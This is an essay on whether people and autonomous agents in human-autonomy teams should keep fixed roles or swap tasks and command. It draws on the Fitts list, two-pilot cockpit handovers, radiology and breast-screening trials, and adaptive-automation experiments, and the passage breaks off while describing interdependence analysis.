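# Fixed or Interchangeable Roles in Teams of Humans and Autonomous Agents

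## What it means for a person and a machine to swap roles

In a human-autonomy team, at least one person and at least one autonomous agent depend on each other to reach a common goal. An autonomous agent is a machine or software system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without step-by-step instruction. The team's designers must decide whether the person and the agent keep fixed roles or can swap them, and whether swapping also transfers the authority to give orders.

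Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, described a control station for defending a base with a dozen simulated unmanned vehicles. The operator calls a "play", a template of behaviour for reaching a goal, instead of steering each vehicle. The software then chooses the vehicles, plans their routes and recommends courses of action.

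Suppose an alarm goes off at the north gate. The operator and the software would swap roles if, for the next hour, the software decided which alarms to answer and directed the operator to take the controls of one vehicle and look at a figure by the fence. If the operator instead calls a new play, the roles stay the same, because the operator still gives the orders and the software still works out how to follow them. If the operator dislikes a route and draws another by hand, one task moves from the software to the person, but few people would call that a swap of roles, and the task will probably move back with the next alarm.

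A task is a single piece of work, such as drawing one route. A role is a lasting set of tasks, authority and responsibility that one team member holds. Authority is the power to carry out, stop or reassign a task. Responsibility means being answerable for how a task turns out, whoever carried it out. A task, the authority over it and the responsibility for it can belong to different parties. For example, the software may plan a route and the operator approve it, while the operator's commander is answerable if the vehicle crashes.

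Calling a group a team tells us little about who runs it. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies study of military uses, rejected the assumption that teammates must be equal in capabilities, responsibilities or authority. It also found that researchers generally accept that the human should be in charge.

The kind of machine also matters. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) observed in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* that a pilot sets the heading on an autopilot much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift, but that the same pilot would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. The autopilot takes over a task within limits fixed by its designer, whereas the drone would hold a role because it would have to judge for itself when the pilot needed help.

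### Three senses of "interchangeable"

Swapping roles sometimes means only that a designer could give a job to either a person or a machine. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* reports an experiment with 30 three-member crews, each operating a remotely piloted aircraft to photograph targets. The navigator and photographer were always participants. The pilot was a software agent in ten crews, a randomly assigned participant in another ten, and a well-trained experimenter in the rest. Either a person or a software agent could be the pilot, but the design did not call for the pilot to be replaced partway through.

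Swapping a task during the work is harder for both parties, because whoever takes over has to continue something already under way. Some US Air Force fighters carry a system that takes over the flight controls when it detects an imminent collision with the ground. The National Academies noted that the system has been credited with saving several lives, and that it may also make pilots complacent. The system takes over one task from the pilot but could not replace the pilot for a whole mission. A machine can therefore swap a task with a person without being able to do that person's whole job.

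Some teams swap roles only in practice sessions. In cross-training, an established method with human crews, teammates practise each other's roles before the real work in order to coordinate better. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, tried it on a small assembly job in which a person places screws in three positions and a robot drills them. Those of the 36 participants who cross-trained worked with a virtual robot, alternating between their real role and the robot's.

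Each arrangement gave the robot's program different information. While the person placed screws, the program learned what to expect from them by recording what they did after each robot move. It used these records to estimate T(s, a, s′), the probability that the job would pass from state s to state s′ when the robot took action a. After the switch, the person drilled, which showed the program what the person wanted the robot to do. For every action a that the person chose in state s, the program added a fixed amount to R(s, a), its measure of how desirable that action was for the robot. It then computed a new plan from both estimates, and the cycle began again.

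MIT News reported that the teams kept to their designated roles during the real task. The robot never had to place a physical screw. A team can swap roles in training even if its members could not swap them on the job. Similarly, the aircraft experiment had an interchangeable seat, but the team members never traded roles.

### Who divides the work, and when

Function allocation means deciding which tasks go to people and which go to machines. Under fixed allocation, the division is set before the work starts and does not change. For example, the software plans every route and the operator chooses every play for the whole shift. Adaptable allocation lets a person change the division during the work. An operator on a quiet night might take over route planning for three vehicles and give it back when the alarms start. Under adaptive allocation, the system changes the division, using a rule or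 a model. For example, the software might take back route planning after the operator has left two alarms unanswered.

The two similar names stand for different divisions of authority, though the difference is smaller than it may seem. Designers of adaptive systems have used many triggers, including the clock, a critical event, a drop in the person's performance and physiological signs of overload. Lyons and colleagues pointed out that in this kind of automation, the designer or operator sets the threshold and the response beforehand. The machine can then act without further approval, but only under those conditions. A machine that worked out case by case who should do which job would have much more authority.

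Level of automation is a separate concept that describes how much of a given task the machine performs, from none to all. For example, route-planning software might offer three routes, choose one and wait for approval, or send the vehicle off and report afterwards. The level can stay fixed for years or change from minute to minute.

Some researchers object that level-of-automation scales treat people and machines as substitutes and assume a fixed division of work. The National Academies recorded the reply of two defenders, David Kaber and Mica Endsley, that levels can and do shift over time and that a scale simply describes the ways a team may share control of a function. On that reading, a level of automation does not indicate whether the person and the machine are interchangeable, because a machine that can do all of one task may still be unsuited to the rest of the job.

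Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, an operator with situation awareness sees that vehicle seven is low on fuel, realises that it cannot reach the north gate, and expects a gap in the patrol there in ten minutes. A person who is out of the loop has stopped following an automated task and is slow or unable to step in. For instance, an operator who has let the software run the patrols for an hour must first find out where the vehicles are when it fails. Being out of the loop is most dangerous during a takeover, when a task passes from the machine to a person during the work, whether planned or not.

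### The two-pilot cockpit

Airline crews routinely trade roles in flight, which makes them the natural human model for role swapping. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, while the pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The FAA's *Roles and Responsibilities for Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)* (2015), a safety alert from the US aviation regulator, recommends that airlines define the roles so that at every moment one pilot is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. The pilot flying stays engaged in flying even with the autopilot on, and should hand over the aircraft and become the pilot monitoring before doing anything distracting. According to AOPA, the American pilots' association, the reason for a swap can be as small as wanting to adjust a seat.

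Two pilots can trade roles partly because each can do either job. Both have completed the training for their aircraft, and *My Aircraft!*, a safety article from the insurer Global Aerospace, gives this as the reason they trust each other.

They also watch the same displays. A panel called the flight mode annunciator shows which automatic functions are guiding the aircraft. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) requires both pilots to stay aware of it, and advises them to keep "mentally flying the aircraft" while the autopilot or a colleague flies it. Small tasks can disrupt this monitoring. One airline required an announcement to passengers at 10,000 feet, but dropped the rule after realising that the announcement split the crew's attention just when new altitudes and radio frequencies were likely to come in.

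In a handover, one pilot assigns the role aloud, the other accepts it aloud, and they review the state of the aircraft. For a pilot returning from a break, the FAA recommends a formal briefing with a list of required items. Airlines prescribe the words, and AOPA holds that the exact wording matters less than everybody using the same words. According to the magazine Aviation Safety, a muddled exchange can result in nobody flying the aircraft, or in both pilots fighting each other's inputs because each believes they are flying.

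A captain who hands control of the aircraft to the first officer still commands the flight. Cockpit practice is therefore good evidence that people can trade demanding work safely, but it doesn't show whether they can trade command safely.

A person and a software agent rarely start with as much in common as two pilots do. The agent was prepared for the job differently and may read sensor data directly, while the person sees a summary on a screen. A warning tone gives the person much less information than a colleague's briefing would. Mixed teams also seem slower to reorganise. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws on research with remotely piloted aircraft, found that they struggled to do so when faced with novel problems. It attributed their weaker team awareness to agents that were poor at anticipating and coordinating. Those are faults of particular agents,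 and better ones might not have them.

### The roles people and AI hold in experiments

Few experiments have come close to a full swap of roles between people and machines. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, classified 54 studies from papers published before April 2025. In 42 studies the roles were "functional", meaning that members did different jobs that were not interchangeable. In the other 12 they were "divisional", meaning that every member could do every part. Leadership rotated in three studies, while one member led throughout in 29 and several led at once in 22. People managed others in 20 studies and AI did so in two, whereas AI advised in 32 and people in four.

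The most common of their five main team types, with 18 studies, is the AI assistant, where the software might suggest a label for an image and a person makes the final decision. In 11 studies, three or more members hold different jobs and work closely together. Six more pair a person with an AI in a back-and-forth task where each has a separate part, such as chopping or frying in the cooking game *Overcooked*. People and AI do the same job only in the two smallest types, which total seven studies. In some of these they play *Rocket League*, a game of football with cars, and in one they answer quiz questions together.

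Even the 12 divisional studies show less swapping than the label suggests, because the label records what members could do, which is interchange at design time. Two *Rocket League* teammates, for example, can both chase the ball without ever handing a task to each other. In the image-labelling teams, authority fixes the roles more than ability does. The person could do the whole job alone and the software can also produce a label, but Hughes and Habli still class the roles as fixed, in part because only the person may make the final decision.

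One of the three studies with rotating leadership used the card game *Hanabi*, in which a person and an AI both give hints, discard and play cards, so it is a modest test of whether a machine can take charge. The review's search covered only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it may have missed experiments published under "human-autonomy teaming" and similar names.

### Three positions

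Designers can keep every role fixed, let tasks move between people and machines while people keep command, or let command move as well. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) support the second option in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of 104 studies. They concluded that teaming works best when, among other things, users can adjust the AI's autonomy and what they delegate to it from one phase of a task to the next, though they did not formally grade the quality of the studies. Adaptive allocation falls under the second option if a person set the rule, and under the third if the machine makes the choice.

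| Position | What may move during the work | Who decides | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | Nothing | The designer, beforehand | The team cannot adjust when one member fails or has too much to do |
| Tasks move, people keep command | Tasks and levels of automation | A person, on the spot or through a rule set in advance | The person is too busy to reassign work, or takes over a task while out of the loop |
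| Full interchange | Tasks, roles and the power to command and reassign | Whichever member is better placed, including the machine | A person answers for decisions that the machine made |

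## The case for fixed and separate roles

The best-known argument for giving people and machines separate work comes from a study of air traffic control. In 1950 the Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning the future American system, funded ten psychologists to set out what research was needed on the people who would run the system. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), begins with the question of which functions should go to people and which to machines. Engineers call its half-page answer the Fitts list, after the report's editor, Paul Fitts.

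They judged that people surpassed the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to a general rule, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. For example, a driver can recognise their own car when it is dusty, badly lit and seen from an odd angle, which no instrument of 1951 could do. But pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments, much longer than an autopilot would have taken.

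To apply the Fitts list, a designer breaks the job into functions and asks whether a human or a machine does each one better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, state the literal rule that the designer should automate whatever the machine does better and give the rest to the operator. In a control station for unmanned vehicles, the software plans the route because that is calculation, while the operator decides whether the figure by the fence is an intruder or a lost hiker because that takes judgement.

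The list justifies a fixed allocation only if the same party remains better at a task for the whole job. This is a safe assumption for reaction time, since no pilot will become quicker than the autopilot during a flight. The assumption is weaker for tasks that either party could do acceptably, which the list ignores. De Winter and Dodou quote the engineer William Rouse, who said in 1994 that frustration with such lists had led to the idea of reassigning tasks during the work.

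### Machines that watch people

In 1951, Fitts and colleagues thought it was backwards to have people watch over automatic machines, as engineers commonly expected. People who have little to do for long periods become bored and inattentive, and some fall asleep. An alarm might wake them, but they still could not decide sensibly without knowing what the air traffic had been doing just before the emergency. The group therefore urged great caution in assuming that a person could take over from a failed machine.

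They proposed that machines should generally monitor people. A controller would direct the aircraft, and equipment would prevent the controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The railways had already divided the work this way, with people keeping the trains moving and mostly automatic machinery guarding against collisions.

Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that commissioned the work, warned in the foreword that readers might dispute the proposal, and Fitts and his colleagues listed the claim that people monitor poorly as a hypothesis to test. An account of system design published by HFES, the professional society for human factors, calls the proposal a "once radical notion" that is now a cornerstone of the field.

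A British breast-screening study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, uses the same arrangement today. Two people read every mammogram (breast X-ray), and a third settles any disagreement. None of them can see the software's results. If they decide not to recall a woman for further tests but the software flags her mammogram, two or three senior readers look again at the regions it marked. The software checks the readers' work but cannot recall anyone.

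### Complementary or comparable

Jordan, an early critic of the list, accepted all the facts on it but rejected the comparison between people and machines. In a 1963 paper that de Winter and Dodou quote, Jordan argued that if a person is comparable to a machine, a machine can replace that person. Comparing the two means describing human work in a machine's terms, and engineers can in principle build a machine to fit any such description. A designer who keeps comparing them will therefore end up designing people out of the system. Jordan saw people as flexible but inconsistent, and machines as consistent but completely inflexible. They were complementary, so the designer's job was to combine them.

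If Jordan was right, people and machines can't swap roles, because neither can supply what the other brings. This is a firmer basis for separate roles than a list of which is better at each task, since a small improvement in the machine would not weaken it. But complementary partners may also need to work closely on the same task, as many later critics of the list concluded. Jordan's premise is also weaker now, because software that chooses vehicles and replans their routes has some flexibility, even if it has less than an experienced operator.

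In 1962 Fitts himself had second thoughts, calling his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He wrote that being unable to build a machine that matches a person at some function only shows how little psychologists understand that function.

De Winter and Dodou think he was too hard on himself. They treat the list as a scientific theory and judge it by six criteria. They argue that its assumptions are plausible, because better performance is the main reason people automate. It agrees with what psychologists know, it is easy to understand, and few rivals are simpler. It fits the way engineers have divided the work in aircraft, robots and cars, where machines mostly collect data and run the automatic controls while people diagnose, plan and decide. It applies to both mental and physical work, and it still broadly held true sixty years later.

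De Winter and Dodou say that the list, read as a theory, explains allocations designers have already made and is not meant to guide new ones. This limits their defence, because designers might divide work as the list predicts and still divide it badly. Their criticism of the alternatives is more useful to someone building a system. They say that models that include workload and timing tend to cover one narrow application, such as when to show messages to a driver, and that theories of complementarity don't establish whether a particular function should be automated.

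### Separate roles in radiology

The current version of the argument comes from radiology. Radiologists usually use scan-reading software as an assistant, looking at both the image and the software's findings before deciding. In July 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician-scientist at Scripps Research, argued in the journal *Radiology* that this joint reading had fallen short and that radiologists and software should have separate roles. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), an announcement from the society that publishes the journal, describes their three models.

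In the AI-first model, the software starts the work, such as by gathering the patient's history from electronic records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist starts the diagnosis and the software handles tasks such as writing the report and recommending follow-up. In the case allocation model, software handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest, depending on each case's complexity and clarity.

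Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that case allocation was the most promising. AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* lists three forms of it: software rules out the normal cases, cases go to readers according to risk, or the allocation varies with each case's complexity. Under case allocation, the software and the radiologist do the same job for different patients. Either could read a given scan, but a case assigned to only one of them stays with that reader.

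Rajpurkar and Topol blame the failure of joint reading on automation bias, in which a radiologist accepts wrong output from the software, and automation neglect, in which a radiologist discounts correct output. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* quotes their view that merging the radiologist's and the software's work into a single process can lead to both errors.

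The case for separate roles rests partly on an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, which summarises a lecture by Rajpurkar, reports that the software alone beat 78% of them on a standard measure of separating diseased from healthy images, and 90% on a measure of how far estimates were from the correct answer. Yet software assistance did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, and Rajpurkar's team attributed this to radiologists neglecting the software's advice. Assistance worked best when the clinician was unsure and the software's confidence was high, and it did harm when the software's confidence was low. Rajpurkar therefore proposed that software read the cases where its confidence is high and clinicians read the rest, seeing the software's prediction only when they are unsure themselves.

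Separation prevents both mistakes in one sense, because nobody has to weigh the software's output against their own judgment. But the team has in effect decided to trust the software completely on the cases it reads alone. Nobody will correct a confident error in those cases, so the arrangement's safety depends on how well somebody chose the threshold beforehand.

### What the screening trials show

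Breast screening is a good place to test this, because many European programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, distinguishes three ways of adding AI to such a programme. The AI can act as an independent second reader, sort the exams, or add marks to the images for both radiologists to see as they read, which is called joint reading.

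In the AITIC trial, which Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, software sorted the exams of 31,301 women and classified the low-risk ones as normal without a radiologist looking at them. Two radiologists read the rest, about a third of the total, with the software's support. The paired design let the researchers compare this strategy with standard reading on the same women.

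The French Institut national du cancer reports that the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and the number of cancers detected rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Recalls also rose by 14.8%, and the researchers could not show that this increase was within the limit they had set. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. For every 1,000 women screened, the new strategy therefore recalled about seven more and found one more cancer. The extra cancers and recalls came from ordinary digital mammography. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, both rates were stable and the workload fell just as much.

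AITIC is good evidence that separation saves labour, but poor evidence that it finds more cancer, because an exam that the software clears alone cannot add to the number detected. The additional cancers must have been found in the exams that radiologists read with the software's help. The cause may have been the help itself or radiologists having fewer exams to read, and the published rates don't show which.

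In Sweden's MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every exam. Ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* explains that the software sent low-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two, and helped them spot suspicious areas. The researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that AI support reduced screen-reading by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%, with no increase in false positives. In Denmark, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, double reading with AI assistance raised detection from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

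The programmes differ too much to rank, but the Swedish and Danish results do not fit easily with Rajpurkar and Topol's argument. Joint reading seems to have done well in both countries, so its failure with chest X-rays may be due more to that task, or to how the experiment presented the software's output, than to joint reading in general.

Researchers also disagree about whether software should clear exams alone. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review of 21 studies, found that AI performed most consistently as a supervised second reader or a triage tool, and concluded that a negative AI result should not by itself exclude significant disease. Negative results look very reliable when disease is rare. If seven women in 1,000 have cancer, a program that called every exam normal would be right 99.3% of the time but miss every cancer.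 AITIC partly addresses this concern, since its strategy found more cancers overall than standard reading did. Of the 21 studies in the review, 18 were retrospective and none measured patient outcomes.

### The argument from clarity

Another argument for fixed roles doesn't depend on who is better at what. If roles never change during the work, each member knows what to watch, what to practise and what to answer for. An operator who only chooses plays can learn which displays matter for that choice and ignore the rest, and gets better at choosing with every shift. If a vehicle goes astray, nobody has to work out who was steering.

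Fitts and colleagues similarly argued that an efficient air traffic system must clearly divide primary responsibility among people. They proposed that the best-informed person should decide, close to the source of the information, and that nobody should carry too much of the load. A pilot makes decisions about the flight because the pilot knows the aircraft's fuel and icing, while a ground controller, who knows the traffic over a wide area, plans its flow.

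Fixed roles also remove most of the need to manage handovers. Two pilots can trade the controls because they share training, displays and a set form of words, and a mixed team would need some equivalent. The National Academies found that researchers still had to work out when to change the level of automation, who should start the change, and how to avoid sudden peaks in workload and badly timed interruptions.

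A clear role can still be a bad one, however. "Watch this screen all night in case the software fails" is a clear instruction, but it describes the job that Fitts and colleagues thought people did worst. They wanted human roles to be active and interesting. Dividing the tasks also does not settle who is responsible for the machine's share. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), point out that only people are held responsible for consequences. If software clears a mammogram that no radiologist has seen, the division of labour still needs to name a person who is answerable for the result.

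### Does replacing a person change the work?

The main criticism of the list is that it treats automation as a substitution, as if a machine could take over a person's task and leave everything else unchanged. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (the acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that this never happens, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would ask how people and machines can get along together instead of who does what.

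Bradshaw and colleagues point out that writing an essay on a computer is faster than using a pencil, but it requires electricity and different skills. A household robot may do the chores, but its owner now has to set its goals and monitor its progress. They also note that designers expect automation to free up people's attention and reduce the need for human knowledge, but it tends to give people more to keep track of and create a need for new knowledge. Even when automation makes a task more efficient, the organisation often uses the gain to demand more work at a faster pace.

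In AITIC, radiologists found about six cancers in every 1,000 exams under standard reading. Once the software had removed two-thirds of the exams, those who read the rest found about 22 per 1,000. Their task was nominally the same, but a reader who expects cancer in one exam out of 45 may well judge a faint shadow differently from one who expects it in one out of 160. That could be part of the reason for the extra recalls, although the stable recall rate with tomosynthesis suggests that other factors also contributed.

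So a designer who compares a radiologist's past accuracy with the software's is using figures that the new arrangement will change. This is a serious problem for anyone who applies the list only once, and at least as serious for people who want to swap roles, because a swap assumes that either party can take the other's place and find the same job there. Bradshaw and colleagues include adaptive allocation in their history of ideas that turned out to be too simple. They want machines that can work closely with people on shared tasks, and note that in the closest collaborations the idea of handing over a task stops making sense.

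Critics made the same complaint about level-of-automation scales, and David Kaber and Mica Endsley replied that levels can change over time. According to the National Academies, they also argued that the scales give researchers a systematic way to find out how automation affects people's workload, performance and situation awareness, and that system designers cannot avoid the decisions the scales describe.

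Their reply defends the scales, not the Fitts list, and the point about changing levels helps advocates of flexible allocation more than advocates of fixed roles. The argument about measurement is the useful one here. If automation changes human work in ways that researchers can measure, a designer can try out an allocation, see how it affects the people in it, and adjust it before settling on fixed roles. Dekker and Woods are right that a table of abilities won't predict those effects. But someone still has to decide what the software will do, and "get along together" doesn't settle that.

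The same research also shows where separation is risky. The National Academies concluded that AI that completes a whole function, from collecting the data to acting on it, leaves people furthest out of the loop. This is a serious problem in a cockpit, where a person may suddenly have to take over, but less of one in screening, where each exam is separate and a radiologist can read a doubtful one from the beginning. Fixed and separate roles therefore suit work that arrives as separate cases better than continuous work.

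### When the list goes out of date

Any list of what humans and machines each do better will become outdated as machines improve, and parts of the 1951 Fitts list already have. Fitts and colleagues wrote that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, but machine learning now does so. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou cited computers that surpassed people in certain circumstances at chess, face recognition and lip-reading, and they conceded that some of the list's 11 statements might no longer hold. The list also said humans were better at perceiving patterns, but the software in Rajpurkar's chest X-ray study did this better than most of the radiologists.

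Fitts and colleagues compared people with "present-day machines" and cautioned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. Their method can remain useful even if their answers become outdated, provided somebody repeats the comparison with newer machines.

A team can also update its roles without swapping them during the work. A hospital might have radiologists read every chest X-ray this year, test the software over the winter, and let it clear the plainly normal ones starting in the spring. The roles would change without anyone having to take over a half-read scan. Rajpurkar and Topol expect this kind of revision. They call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and radiologists' satisfaction, and for a body to certify AI systems for clinical use. Rajpurkar told RSNA that the whole conversation will change once software can handle the same range of tasks as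 a senior medical resident.

The strength of this reply depends on how long a "job" lasts. Rajpurkar and Topol suggest that a trauma centre might use the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first model when teaching residents. The roles are still fixed, because the change comes at a known time and everyone can prepare for it. But Rajpurkar also mentions workflows that respond to clinical needs in real time. If the hospital switches models because the emergency department has just filled up, it moves tasks during the work and takes on the handovers that fixed roles were supposed to avoid.

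Frequent revision also has drawbacks. Each new allocation needs testing, and people have to learn their new roles before they can rely on them. If the software improves every few months, a hospital that tests carefully may always be working with last year's division of labour. Revising roles between jobs also can't help with a problem that starts and ends during a single job. A review planned for the spring doesn't help an operator who faces three alarms at once on a night shift, so a team with fixed roles must either keep spare capacity for such nights or let one of the alarms wait.

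## The case for letting tasks move while people keep command

An operator who faces three alarms at once could hand the software some of the work that people normally do, and take it back when the workload drops. Supporters of this arrangement accept that people and machines have different strengths, but they doubt that a designer can settle the division of work in advance, because conditions change during the job. The workload may jump, or a camera may fail, so that a vehicle that could patrol alone now needs somebody to steer it. The operator may also hear on the radio that a hiker is lost near the fence, information unavailable to the software.

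*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025), a framework for designing mixed teams, holds that neither people nor agents have fixed responsibilities and that the team must keep looking for the division of work that suits the current situation. Its premise is that the system stays centred on people, which in practice means that a person makes each change to that division, approves it, can override it, or wrote the rule behind it.

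People can keep stronger or weaker control over a task they hand to a machine. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) distinguishes management by permission, where the machine waits for consent, from management by exception, where it goes ahead unless a person objects. The machine may do the same task in both cases, but a person has less control in the second. Some systems, like the one that steers a fighter jet away from the ground, act without consent because there is no time to ask. People keep command over such a system only in the sense that they decided beforehand when it may act and, ideally, can still overrule it.

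### How a task changes hands

A system that moves tasks between people and agents needs rules for when to start a change, how long to keep it and when to end it. Feigh and colleagues observed that researchers had concentrated on when to start a change, even though autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly had caused accidents.

They sorted the possible triggers into five groups: the operator, the machine, the environment, the task or mission, and time or place. The clock is the simplest trigger, but it has limited use alone because time passes whether or not anybody needs help. An outside event, such as an alarm, is easy to detect and explain. Progress through a task is harder to use because the software has to infer what the person is doing without constantly prompting them. A drop in performance shows that something is wrong, but only after mistakes have begun.

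Measuring the person's state might give an earlier warning, and it can justify giving the person either more or less to do. *Adaptive automation*, a study of distracted driving, describes a car that could return some or all control to an inattentive driver and take some from an overloaded one. The choice of trigger seems to matter for trust. *Teaming with Technology*, a meta-analysis that found lower workload with adaptive automation, linked triggers based on events or the person's state to healthier trust. It also warned that switching after a drop in performance can erode trust if the switch is opaque or badly timed.

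The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory built a complete cycle of this kind. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 Army aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: pressing buttons when lights came on, tuning radios according to spoken instructions, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing the fuel in two tanks.

The software estimated the pilots' workload from the state of their tasks, not from bodily measurements. The researchers had already modelled the workload for all 192 combinations of task states, so the software could look up a score for the current one. Because the scenario followed a script, it could also project the score five seconds ahead. When the score crossed an upper threshold, the software picked the task whose removal would reduce workload the most and turned its switch red. When the score fell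 below a lower threshold, a switch turned green to suggest that the pilot take a task back.

In half of the sessions, the pilots decided whether to follow these suggestions. In the other half, the software made the changes itself and the pilots could not override them. The pilots kept command only in the first version, and they also maintained a better understanding of the situation under it. The researchers set the automation to perform at about 80% on most tasks, so that handing everything over would not always be the best choice.

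Vogl and colleagues also tested how much to tell the pilot. Half of the sessions included a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds. The researchers concluded that the panel increased workload and recommended leaving it out in busy phases of flight. Their averages only weakly support this advice, since pilots rated their workload at about 61 out of 100 with or without the panel and scored higher with it on questions about what would happen next. A short signal may be enough to announce a change, but the experiment doesn't show how much explanation should come with it.

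The gap between the two thresholds keeps a task from switching back and forth between the person and the software. If the software took over a task at a workload score of 60 and returned it at anything below 60, taking the task would lower the score and trigger its return, which would raise the score again. With a return threshold of 40, the software keeps the task until the workload has clearly fallen.

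### From a signal to a decision

A pilot whose heart beats faster may be tired, frightened or simply working hard and well. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, argues that designers need separate evidence that a measurement is reliable, that it identifies the person's mental state, that this state is about to harm performance, and that moving a task would prevent the harm. Vogl cites an experiment in which heart-rate triggers caused more reallocations than performance triggers did, and points out that more interventions are not necessarily better.

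Vogl illustrates the argument with an invented case. A pilot is flying an instrument approach by hand, and sensors detect a moderately raised physiological response. The flying is accurate and the radio replies are prompt, so the system does nothing. Then the pilot's gaze narrows to one part of the display, the replies slow, and the aircraft starts to drift. The system forecasts that it will leave the permitted path within 30 seconds. The system doesn't take the controls, because there is no evidence that this would help, but it postpones a routine reminder until the busy phase is over.

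Nobody has tested the full scheme, and a system that requires so much evidence might intervene too rarely. But the example gives designers a sensible order in which to try interventions. Delaying a reminder does little harm and is easy to undo, so it needs less justification than taking over a task, and far less than taking over the aircraft.

### Requirements for a workable allocation

Human-factors engineers list five requirements for any division of work, whether or not it changes during the job. One is that each member must be able to do every task in its share, taken one at a time. But designers often judge a machine by its performance in expected conditions, then leave the person to deal with whatever it can't do.

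Each member must also be able to manage all its tasks at once. Cockpit automation lowers the average workload, but when air traffic control changes the route, the crew may suddenly have to reprogram the automation while answering the controller and looking for new charts. Each member's tasks should also make sense together. Someone given unrelated leftover tasks has to gather different information for each one and can't easily adjust the work when conditions change.

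The teamwork that the division creates must also be reasonable. Splitting a job creates new work, such as passing messages, waiting for a partner to finish and checking the result, and the amount depends on how the job is split. For example, if the operator picks the vehicles and the software plans the routes, every change of vehicle needs a message and a new plan.

The division of tasks must suit the way the work unfolds. An aircraft's pitch and speed affect each other, so if a pilot controls the pitch while an automatic throttle controls the speed, the pilot will have to correct for the throttle's changes. Even a clear division of tasks can therefore leave two team members disturbing each other's work. This requirement complicates the case for moving tasks, because people work best when they can predict their surroundings, and each reallocation makes those surroundings less predictable.

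Finally, designers should decide the division deliberately and early, before they build the technology and its displays. If they discover a bad division later, a redesign may cost so much that they rely on procedures and training to work around it.

A team that moves tasks has to meet these requirements in every arrangement it might switch into. Four tasks that either party can do, as in the Army simulator, can be divided in 16 ways, and ten tasks can be divided in 1,024. No laboratory can try all 1,024 with real operators, so it makes sense to allow only a few arrangements that people can name, test and rehearse.

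### Delegation by plays

Plays, like those in the base-defence station, are one way to do this. As the National Academies describe it, a play breaks a goal into smaller tasks but leaves some choices open. The person can make those choices when delegating, or leave them to the agent.

Suppose the operator calls a play for investigating an alarm and names the north gate. The operator could leave the rest to the software, or add that vehicle seven must stay where it is because its fuel is low, or that whichever vehicle goes should keep off the road. On a quiet night, the operator might specify all of this and watch the vehicle the whole way. With three alarms, the operator can call the play three times and leave the rest to the software. The operator decides in each call how much work to delegate.

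Plays also make it easier to report problems. If the operator calls a play that should put a camera on the gate within four minutes, the software can report a delay as a departure from that plan, so the operator doesn't have to infer it from a dot on a map.

The National Academies reported that plays reduce operators' workload, even in situations the plays were not designed for. They were less sure how plays affect situation awareness. An operator who hands over a long sequence of tasks with one command may notice less of what happens next and miss the moment to step in.

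The operator therefore needs ways to delegate less as well as more. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes an interface by Calhoun and colleagues that let pilots switch between four modes during a mission, from manual control up to plays. The approach looked promising for one person supervising several aircraft, but participants also wanted to be able to use several modes within a single task. For instance, an operator might want to aim the camera by hand while the software flies the aircraft.

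### Who could do it, and who could help

A playbook names a team's arrangements, but designers still have to find out which ones would work. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for this called interdependence analysis. Bradshaw is one of the critics who objected to treating machines as substitutes for people, and the method reflects that objection. For each task, the designer asks who could do it and who could support whoever does it, then works out what the two must be able to observe, predict and direct in each other.

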